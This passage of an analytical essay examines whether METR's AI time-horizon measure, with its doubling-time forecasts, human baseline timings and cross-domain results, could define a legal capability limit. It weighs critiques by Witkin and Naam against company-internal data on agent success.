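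That evidence is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. The doubled rate also refers to progress on a general capability index, not time horizons. If time horizons had sped up as much, their doubling time should have fallen to about two months by now, but the 3.6-month figure is well above that. However, a line fitted over several years responds slowly to a change that began in late 2025, so the horizon data do not refute the claim.

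The shape of the growth curve has little effect on when the horizon would reach a nearby limit, but a large effect if the limit is distant. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would rise from 16 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, in about 12 months, and from 16 hours to about 20,000, ten years of full-time work, in 37 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, those rises would take about 11 and 24 months, and the horizon would be infinite after 36 months. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, reaching ten years of work would take 60 months.

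The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter of this kind, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Kwa wrote in January 2026 that changing it alone could move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to determine its value. A legislature could therefore predict with some confidence when AI will reach a limit of a few hundred hours, but a prediction for a limit of many work-years, which might be closer to superintelligence, would depend largely on a guess about the shape of the curve.

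### Two forecasts that missed

Before GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly including an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of a little over 2 hours on the task suite then in use. Larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had not produced an 8-hour horizon.

Cotra made the opposite mistake when she forecast, on 14 January 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about 5 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

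Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR's corrected estimate of 3 March put its time horizon at roughly 12 hours. Measured in doublings, the horizon had covered more than half the distance to Cotra's median forecast within two months. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she looked at the tasks themselves. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least once and four reliably. On 5 March she wrote that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could still be measured.

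By late November the published figure was about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the upper end of her January range and well short of her March guess. The comparison isn't exact, because TH2 has different tasks and companies have released newer models since GPT-6 Astra. Still, extrapolating from 5 hours in November 2025 at the 109-day doubling time on TH1.0 would have done better than either forecast, giving about 51 hours a year later. The long-run rate gives about 18 hours, and the 89-day rate on TH1.1 gives about 87. All three rates were in METR's January release, and nobody could have known then which would turn out closest. A legislature would have to choose among such rates for a period several times as long.

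### How long until a fixed limit?

The number of months until AI reaches a limit is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. TH1.1 could measure horizons reliably up to about 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That is 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

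From the leading models' 40-hour horizon in November 2026, AI would reach a one-month limit after 2.1 more doublings, around July 2027 at the faster rate and early in 2028 at the slower one. METR's 2025 paper had extrapolated the long-run trend to reach one month in about 2030. If *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is right that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and growing more slowly, a limit measured on that kind of work would take longer to reach.

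A limit is meant to be reached eventually, so that is no objection to having one, but the law has to be in force first. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours when legislators start, and they need three years to pass a law and set up the testing. At the seven-month rate, the horizon grows about 35-fold in that time, to roughly eight months of full-time work. At the 3.6-month rate, it grows about a thousandfold, to around 20 years of work. If each doubling also takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would exceed any finite limit by the end of the three years. A limit that seems cautious when drafted could be below the capability of ordinary commercial products by the time it takes effect, and the legislature would have to ban products already in wide use or raise the limit.

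Measurement error converts into time in the same way. A factor-of-two error is one doubling, so it shifts the date on which a model appears to reach the limit by seven months at the slower rate and 3.6 months at the faster one. The 2.3-fold timing error from ErnestScribbler's analysis shifts it by about 8 months at the slower rate and 4 months at the faster one. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or 25 months of growth at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one.

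For the public, an error of a few months is tolerable if the alternative is no limit for several years. When growth is faster, the error spans fewer months, but it is no less dangerous because AI also changes more in each month. A company near the limit would find the error less tolerable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so an error of 3.6 months can decide whether an entire generation of products is legal.

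### Could the limit move with the trend?

A statute could raise a time-horizon limit automatically, as tax thresholds often rise with inflation. If the limit followed the measured trend, it would never stop anything. It could instead rise on a slower schedule fixed in advance, for example by doubling every year. Starting at 40 hours, such a limit would reach a work-month in about two years and a work-year in between five and six. Limiting the pace this way might be a good rule, but it would eventually permit superintelligence unless the schedule had an end point, and the legislature would have to choose a fixed number for that.

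Indexing makes more sense for the early warning than for the ceiling. A law could require a company to notify the regulator when a model reaches some fraction of the limit, and adjust that fraction so the regulator always gets the same amount of notice. For 12 months' notice, the fraction is 2^(−12/D), where D is again the doubling time in months. That is about 30% of the limit when horizons double every seven months, and 10% when they double every 3.6 months. A law written in early 2025 with a 30% trigger, intended to give a year's notice, would now give about six months.

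The regulator would need a rule for estimating the doubling time, D, including how many years of data to use, because in January 2026 that choice alone changed the estimate from 196 days to 89. The rule would also need to allow for jumps. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon went from about 5 hours to 12, or about 1.3 doublings in two and a half months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year's notice covers about 3.3 doublings, so one such release would use up more than a third of them in about a fifth of the year.

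## Which humans set the times?

Every date and notice period calculated above depends on how long people took when METR timed them. Different people, or the same people working on different terms, would have taken different amounts of time, and this would have changed every AI's horizon.

### The people and their pay

METR used more than 800 timed human attempts at tasks, which it calls human baselines, for TH1.0, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The people who attempted the longer tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. According to Kwa and colleagues, most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR staff did the 66 tasks that take only seconds. They used a web app that started the clock after they had read the general instructions, because the usual setup adds too much overhead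 to time a two-second task accurately.

For the HCAST tasks, METR paid outside contractors for up to 8 hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For the RE-Bench tasks, people had a fixed 8 hours to get the best score they could, and they were allowed to use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that these tools may have raised the human scores. Higher human scores would also have lowered the agents' horizons somewhat, because those scores set the pass mark for the agents.

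These contractors were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the tasks look shorter and so shortens the horizons. Kwa, writing for METR, adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Using faster people to set the times would give every AI a shorter horizon, so a limit with the same number of hours would permit more capable systems. A legislature trying to prevent superintelligence might still want the best humans to set the times, because superintelligence is defined against them.

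### Newcomers and insiders

The contractors were also new to whatever they worked on, which has the opposite effect and lengthens their times. METR tested this effect on a handful of real issues from one of its own code repositories. On four of them, it could compare a contractor's time with that of a maintainer, someone who looks after the code and knows it well. Three of the issues took a maintainer about 5 minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it.

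The contractors were therefore 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes. The ratios may not hold for longer tasks, though. In all four cases the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple. If so, the insider would need about half an hour to an hour for the newcomer's two-hour task, and the difference would hardly matter on a 40-hour task. But a 40-hour task might also require knowing far more of the project, and these four small fixes can't show whether it would.

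The AI agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. One of the 5-minute jobs was to write simple comments in ten Python files, and no agent managed it in about 30 runs. Contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a time horizon corresponds better to the labour of someone with little background than to that of an experienced employee.

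METR designed its test tasks to need little background, so the gap is probably smaller within the task suite. Even there, contractors in a sample of recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. A legislator who hears that an AI has a 10-hour horizon will probably picture ten hours of work by a competent member of staff, which overstates what METR measured.

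### From several attempts to one number

METR has typically had about four human attempts per task, by Nguyen and Fithian's account, and has to turn them into a single length.

METR's method for setting task lengths uses only the successful human attempts. For HCAST, that meant 286 of roughly 460 attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in 3 hours and two others give up after 5. The method gives the task a length of 3 hours, although two of the three people evidently needed more than 5. Leaving out the failures therefore makes tasks look shorter and lowers the AI's horizon. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed.

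METR combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer across the suite. The geometric mean therefore lowers the horizon, but it is well justified because human times spread out roughly evenly on a scale of ratios and it predicts the AI results better.

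Many tasks have no usable human time. METR relied on estimates for 21 of 169 tasks (about 12%) in TH1.0, and for 29% of 228 tasks in TH1.1. For the original suite, researchers based their estimates on informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Barry recalls someone telling him that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured average. If that second-hand figure is right, 40% of tasks estimated at 10 hours would really take less than about 3 hours 20 minutes or more than 30 hours. Such errors can raise or lower a horizon, though on the longest tasks they probably raise it. Witkin, a critic of the METR graph, complains at Transformer that other benchmarks are often no better.

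METR relies on estimates mostly because timing experts on long tasks takes so many hours. Timing four experts on a task that takes a work-month would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time behind TH1.0.

### Redoing the calculation

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis to test how much this matters. He replaced METR's single length for each task with a range of plausible lengths to account for failed attempts, the small number of people per task, and tasks whose length was only estimated. He then calculated how this uncertainty affected the horizons and doubling times. AI wrote almost all the code, which he has put online with its documentation.

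The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. Under a 10-hour ceiling, a model that METR measured at 8 hours would be legal, but including the failures would raise its horizon to between 10.2 and 11.8 hours, making it illegal.

The 2.3-fold effect of a systematic timing error is larger still. The effect would have been roughly the same if everyone METR hired had been as fast as its faster people, or as slow as its slower ones. Two testing bodies could therefore both follow a law that referred only to "a human expert", hire from different ends of that range, and get horizons that differ about fivefold without either making an error.

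ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. A company challenging a ban on its model would need the same data, so a regulator would have to publish it or at least show it to the company.

### How good are the humans at their own test?

METR can also calculate a time horizon for the people it paid to do the tasks, in the same way as for an AI. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of about 1.5 hours, compared with the roughly 8 hours one would expect given that METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task.

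This complicates using the measure to compare AI with people. The same paper gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this test AI had caught up with skilled professionals by that spring. Unless it really had, a 50% horizon means something different for a person than for an AI.

METR rejects the comparison because it thinks the human figure is artificially low. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as lacking the expertise a task required, or giving up because they were bored or had been interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse. METR wanted successful attempts, and people who were stuck could often expect to earn more by guessing or moving on to another task. METR also had a practical reason to leave out the failures, since working out how each task's success rate rises with time would have required many more attempts.

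These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 1.5 hours, but weaker reasons to ignore failures when setting task lengths. Someone who quits after 2 hours out of boredom has shown that they needed more than 2 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can include that information without assuming anything about how long the person would have taken. Kwa accepts that using it would lengthen the task times. The case for excluding a failure is strongest when the person lacked the necessary expertise, because the time is supposed to describe someone qualified. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published four months after the original paper, uses a different rule, under which a task counts as longer if fewer people succeed at it.

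### Reading the horizon where the curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using human failures instead of discarding them. Its author objects to the fixed 50% success threshold because nobody knows whether people could reach it on very long, difficult tasks. In METR's data, people succeed at only about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If humans fall short of 50%, it seems arbitrary to require that rate of an AI before calling it human-level. The author would instead define the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. The AI would be more reliable than people on tasks shorter than the horizon and less reliable on longer ones.

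The success curves for GPT-5 and humans cross at a task length of about 4.5 hours, where both succeed a little over a third of the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2.3 hours. Measured by this crossing point, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The trouble is that the crossing point can be extremely sensitive to the slopes. With METR's logistic curve for both, the crossing point t* satisfies

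ln t* = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

where h is the 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and the subscripts stand for the AI and the humans. A human horizon of 1.5 hours and a 22% success rate at 16 hours imply a β_H of about 0.53. An AI with a 5-hour horizon and a β_A of 0.73 would then cross the human curve at around 120 hours. With a β_A of 0.63 it would cross at about 3,000 hours, and with 0.58 at about 1.7 million. As the slopes become equal, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity.

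Claude Opus 4.5 happened to have almost the same slope as METR's participants, which explains its horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking that number literally and concludes that METR needs better human data. If well-paid people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the human curve becomes flatter and overtakes Claude's at 35.9 minutes. Claude's results are the same in both calculations, so the difference between the two horizons, a factor of about 12 billion, comes from a guess about how hard people would try for better pay.

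A legislature could not write a limit in those units. The method's projected dates are steadier, but a prohibition has to apply to particular systems, and a projected date does not help determine which ones.

Comparing AI with people directly is still worthwhile, but the comparison would be more stable if a regulator fixed the task length and compared success rates. At 16 hours, the curves above give GPT-5 a success rate of about 16% and METR's participants 22%. Better pay might raise the human figure to 50%, a large but manageable change. A law could then prohibit systems that beat experts by a stated margin on tasks of a stated length, as long as those tasks were still hard enough to show a difference between the AI and the people.

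### What a law would have to specify

For the number to be reproducible, a second testing body would have to hire its own experts and get the same task lengths within a known margin. The words "a human expert" are far too vague for that. If legislators wrote down METR's practice for most of its longer tasks, the definition would be something like "a professional with about five years' experience in the field, new to the project, working without AI, paid for up to 8 hours with bonuses for success and speed, and counted only if successful". Each part affects the result, and several should probably change. For instance, the bonus scheme should stop rewarding people for giving up, and the 8-hour limit on pay is too short for a 40-hour task.

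The rule on which AI tools the experts may use would need particular care. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had 8 hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 as an assistant. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the other group reached in 8. If the law let experts use the latest assistant, every new release would shorten the task times, and an AI whose abilities hadn't changed could drop back under the limit. The law would have to forbid AI help or name a fixed version that stays available.

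A legal limit would also need a minimum number of human attempts. If people's times on a task typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average of four successful attempts is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and estimating a task's average time to within 10% would take about 75 people. These random errors mostly cancel out over a couple of hundred tasks. A difference in speed between two groups of recruits doesn't cancel out, but a testing body could correct for it by having new recruits repeat some of the old tasks. If they took 30% longer than the original group, the testing body could scale down their times on the new tasks to match.

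The simplest solution might be to attach a list of tasks and their official times to the regulation instead of timing people again. Every testing body would then use the same times, and nobody could win a case by hiring slower programmers. Errors in the list would become part of the limit, but they would be the same for every company. The list would still need a rule for estimated times, and it would have no measured times for tasks that no human has completed.

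## Does a horizon measured on software tasks describe other work?

An official list of tasks and times would specify which humans a limit refers to, but most of the tasks on it would still be self-contained software problems that a program can score. A limit on superintelligence based on such a list is only as reliable as these tasks are at predicting performance on everything else people do, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude".

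### Other fields

METR measured some of this range in its July 2025 follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The researchers used existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video and robotics, and data on Tesla's self-driving software. For most of these, they could estimate how long the tasks take people, but they had only an overall score for each model. They inferred the horizon that would have produced that score, assuming that success falls with task length along the usual logistic curve.

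Horizons for competition mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were close to those for METR's own software tasks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in these fields, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast as the software ones. Kwa, writing for METR, attributes the gap partly to poor perception. Self-driving horizons grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Kwa also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

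With gaps of this size, an AI with a 10-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the one for computer use would take 19 to 24 months to reach 10 hours. The 2025 ratios may not hold for current models, though, because a single improvement in perception could close much of the gap.

Cybersecurity matters more to a legislature because AI could do serious harm in that field. METR's suites include cybersecurity tasks but average them with the rest. Sean Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) measured the field separately, using hacking exercises and competition problems. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about 6 minutes, with a doubling time of five months. On METR's tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, 18 times as long. Part of that gap probably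 comes again from which humans were timed, since some of Peters's times are those of the first team to solve a competition problem, and such teams are much faster than an ordinary professional. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The two growth rates differ even though they cover the same field, and both estimates predate the models of 2026.

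The cross-domain results are good evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to software. They also count against a single limit in hours, because the same number of hours would mean very different things in different fields.

### When longer does not mean harder

A horizon may be meaningless in some fields, because the calculation assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. That assumption needs to be checked for each new collection of tasks.

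A time horizon doesn't seem to describe how models perform on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. It contains more than 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth a total of $1 million, from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. One would expect models to fail more often on the expensive jobs, because price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer needs. Kwa, writing for METR, says he still doesn't know why they don't.

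Price may be a worse guide to hours than it looks. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers know the code. If so, timing people on the same jobs might bring the usual pattern back. Alternatively, human hours may not predict difficulty for AI on this kind of work, in which case even careful timing wouldn't produce a meaningful horizon. The price data can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that a regulator shouldn't save money by replacing timed attempts with wages or invoices.

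METR's cross-domain study had a similar problem with video. Models could answer more than half the questions about hour-long videos, but a video's length is a poor measure of how hard the questions about it are. Someone may have to watch for an hour to find a fact that is obvious once it appears.

Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with any horizon so that readers can see whether difficulty for AI rises with human time, and considers this especially important for new benchmarks that borrow the method. A law could go further and give a field's horizon no legal effect until independent statisticians have confirmed the relationship on that field's tasks. Software tasks would mostly meet this condition, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays flat. SWE-Lancer would fail it if its tasks were graded by price.

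### Tidy tests and messy work

Even within software, the test tasks differ from a programmer's job. Kwa and colleagues described five systematic differences in the original paper. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to make a limited resource last. A single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts, whereas a real codebase changes while people work on it.

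To find out how much such things matter, they drew up 16 yes-or-no "messiness factors". These include whether the task comes from real life, whether a mistake could be irreversible, whether the agent has to look for information it wasn't given, and whether the instructions leave out how the work will be scored. A task gets one point for each factor that applies. The team scored every task that takes people a minute or longer. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

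Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after Kwa and colleagues accounted for task length. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. Three extra points would therefore lower an agent's success rate from 50% to about 26%. For an agent whose curve has a β of 0.8, making the task nearly four times as long would have the same effect.

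When the team split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, success rates rose over time at similar speeds in both, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of levelling off. This suggests that messy work lags behind tidy work by a roughly constant amount, which is reassuring for forecasters. But the messier half of METR's suite is still fairly tidy, and the study can't show whether the same holds for work with a messiness score of 12.

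Kwa has since noted that METR's staff, like most people who build benchmarks, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. This could also skew the result towards the kinds of work on which AI is about to improve. Any task that a program can mark is also suitable for reinforcement learning, and companies train their models on huge numbers of such tasks. METR would have to make its automatically marked tests more realistic than the companies' training tasks to avoid overestimating performance on real work, and Kwa says this would be hard.

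### Judging the whole piece of work

Some of the gap comes from the marking, because code can pass its tests and still be unusable. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. But when researchers reviewed the code as a maintainer would before accepting it, they found that none of it was ready to use as it stood.

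The agent often solved the central problem but wrote too few tests of its own, left out documentation or produced code that was hard to read. Where its work passed the developers' tests, the researchers estimated that a person would still need about 26 minutes to finish the task, roughly a third of the time the whole task would have taken. By that estimate, the agent saved much of the labour on tasks that would count as complete failures if a maintainer judged them.

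Later evidence is less extreme. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports, because the changes were of poor quality or broke a project's conventions. If that proportion applied to tasks of every length, an agent that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time. It would have no 50% horizon, since even if it passed every test, only half of its work would be accepted.

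Holistic marking is clearly better for predicting how much work AI will take over, but it isn't obviously better for a safety law. Maintainers reject code for missing documentation and awkward style, but a criminal breaking into a hospital's network needs only a program that works. An automatic test of whether the break-in succeeds measures that danger more directly than a maintainer's review would. A legislature worried about misuse might therefore keep the automatic test, while one worried about AI replacing human researchers would need reviewers.

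### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR tested AI on work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks because AI research depends on them. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review's account, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

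Models that can finish a week's worth of programming evidently still have trouble deciding what is worth measuring or which argument is good. This is probably because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

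Owen (2026) reaches a similar answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a separate test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The early evidence from that test is that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

Two tasks are a small sample, and a verdict of "useful" or "not useful" doesn't show how close the best designs came. An AI could move from just below the threshold to just above it in one release. Such tasks are also hard to express in hours. If a model fails every attempt, METR's formula fits equally well with any sufficiently short horizon, so the calculation can't distinguish a model that is close to success from one that is far from it.

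A regulator would have to choose between automated scoring and expert review. A program scores code the same way in every laboratory, but the tasks it can score leave out judgment. Experts can assess judgment, but a different group of them might have found some of the evaluations useful, and a company facing a ban would look for such a group. A law could reduce this problem by appointing several reviewers, hiding from them which designs came from people, and requiring most of them to agree, though this would cost far more than running a script.

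### Witkin's case against the graph

Nathan Witkin draws much harsher conclusions from METR's own caveats. In an essay at Transformer, he argues that the graph "cannot be saved" and that people should look elsewhere for better information.

He starts with the messiness analysis, in which no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He considers that half more realistic and thinks METR should have made this its main result. The figure is dated, because it describes models up to early 2025, and Opus 4.6's horizon a year later was about 12 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the messier tasks also tend to be longer, a plain success rate doesn't separate the effect of messiness from the effect of length, so the comparison at equal length is more informative.

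Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. METR acknowledges that around 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon suite. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks could have leaked into training data in some form, which would raise scores on some tasks but not others.

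When Barry recalculated the horizons for METR without the public tasks, most changed very little, so memorised answers can't account for much of the overall growth. Opus 4.6 was the exception, so Witkin's worry looks minor for the trend but could be serious for a company near a legal limit. The problem would get worse if the regulator published an official list of tasks with their times.

Most of the essay concerns the times humans took to complete the tasks. METR recruited people largely through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. Witkin thinks that the small sample and the hourly pay make the times useless as a measure of what "humans" can do. He expects the times to be too long, which would make the horizons too long. But some of METR's choices, especially leaving out failed attempts, tend to shorten the times, so the net error could be in either direction.

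Witkin has a good reply to the usual defence that errors in the human task times leave the growth rate unchanged. If real specialists are much faster on long tasks but not on short ones, correcting the times would narrow the range of task lengths and make growth look slower. The little evidence available points the other way. If newcomers lose about an hour whatever the job, as METR's comparison of contractors with its own maintainers suggested, then METR overstates the times of short tasks by the largest proportion, and correcting them would widen the range and make growth look faster. But that comparison covered only four small jobs, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for errors that grow with difficulty.

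METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but two readers replied to Witkin below the essay. One said the graph plainly contains some information, so the useful question is how much it should change one's mind, and asked Witkin for concrete, testable predictions. That reader also recalled that some critics had expected the exponential trend to hold only for software, and thought METR's cross-domain study had probably proved them wrong. The other largely accepted Witkin's criticism of the hour figures but said they hardly matter, because people care about the straight line on a logarithmic graph.

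The second reply is a reasonable defence of the graph as a forecasting tool, but a straight trend line won't help a court decide whether a particular system exceeds a limit set in hours.

### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

Witkin argued from the design of the tests, while Ramez Naam used data on actual work that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026. Naam compared the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those he calculated from the companies' reports. An 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed four times in five. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

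He also gives larger ratios. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each company's results with the benchmark scores of the models it was using. The larger ones appear to compare work done with one company's models against the best model from any company.

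The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how coding agents perform on the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, in two bands of estimated human effort. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours, on a scale of ratios) gives the horizons in the last two columns:

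| 2026 | Success on 2–4 h tasks | Success on 4–8 h tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of the OpenAI data looks about right. There is also a gap at the 50% level, where METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, roughly 18 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes that the internal data imply. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's staff may have used other models in October.

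Naam adds that the internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The table suggests that this finding depends heavily on the success rate he chose. From March to October, the implied 80% horizon rose by only about 30%, but the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. That is a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its old seven-month trend. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they are extrapolated from tasks of 2 to 8 hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

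### Does the comparison hold up?

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. The most technical one concerns his use of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR hasn't published a horizon for every model, so he inferred the missing ones from the ECI. The conversion extrapolates beyond 16 hours, where METR's older measurements were unreliable, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or four. But it would have to be wrong by five doublings to remove a 33-fold gap, and the rough comparison with METR's own figure for GPT-6 Astra doesn't use the index.

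Others suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead. That would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own scores. But the possibility limits what Naam can say about the industry, and he criticises Anthropic for redacting so much of METR's assessment of its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google. It says AI is automating some components, but humans remain involved.

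The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist, while METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise October's implied 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Even this large correction would explain less than a threefold difference in either horizon.

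METR and OpenAI probably also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task. OpenAI's bands depend on estimates of human effort, and if those estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, they will be much shorter than METR's method would give. On METR's four small jobs, newcomers needed 64 to 93 minutes more than insiders. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes would then take a newcomer 76 to 105 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about four- or fivefold. Allowing for impossible tasks as well would reduce it to three- or fourfold. This calculation relies on four data points, but they involve jobs of about the right length.

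Messiness could explain the rest of the gap, or even most of it, without any difference in how the tasks were timed. A 33-fold difference corresponds to five or six extra messiness points, using Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 8 percentage points per factor and a β of 0.8. That would take METR's average task from about 3 points to about 9, the bottom of the range for writing a research paper. Naam's result is therefore roughly what one might have predicted from METR's 2025 data.

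The famous time-horizon charts measure something narrower than many readers think, though Naam goes too far in concluding that they are wrong. A one-week horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand a model a week of its own research. The gap between benchmark and real performance amounts to five doublings of the horizon. If legislators chose a limit of 167 hours to represent a month of ordinary office work, models would reach it on a benchmark about 18 months before they reached it in real work if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about three years before if they double every seven months.

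Switching the law to company data would remove that gap but create worse problems. The companies choose which tasks to give agents and estimate both the human times and the success rates. A person who steps in may also interrupt an agent that would have succeeded. Under a ceiling, a firm could lower its measured horizon by asking its staff to intervene more often.

In the internal data, agents' success also varies greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts agents' success at monitoring training runs with their 75% failure rate on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the horizon for monitoring would be 11 to 39 times as long as the horizon for inference code, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. Both are technical jobs inside one AI company,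 so even a limit confined to "AI research" would average over very unequal abilities.

### Prohibiting the wrong system, or permitting it

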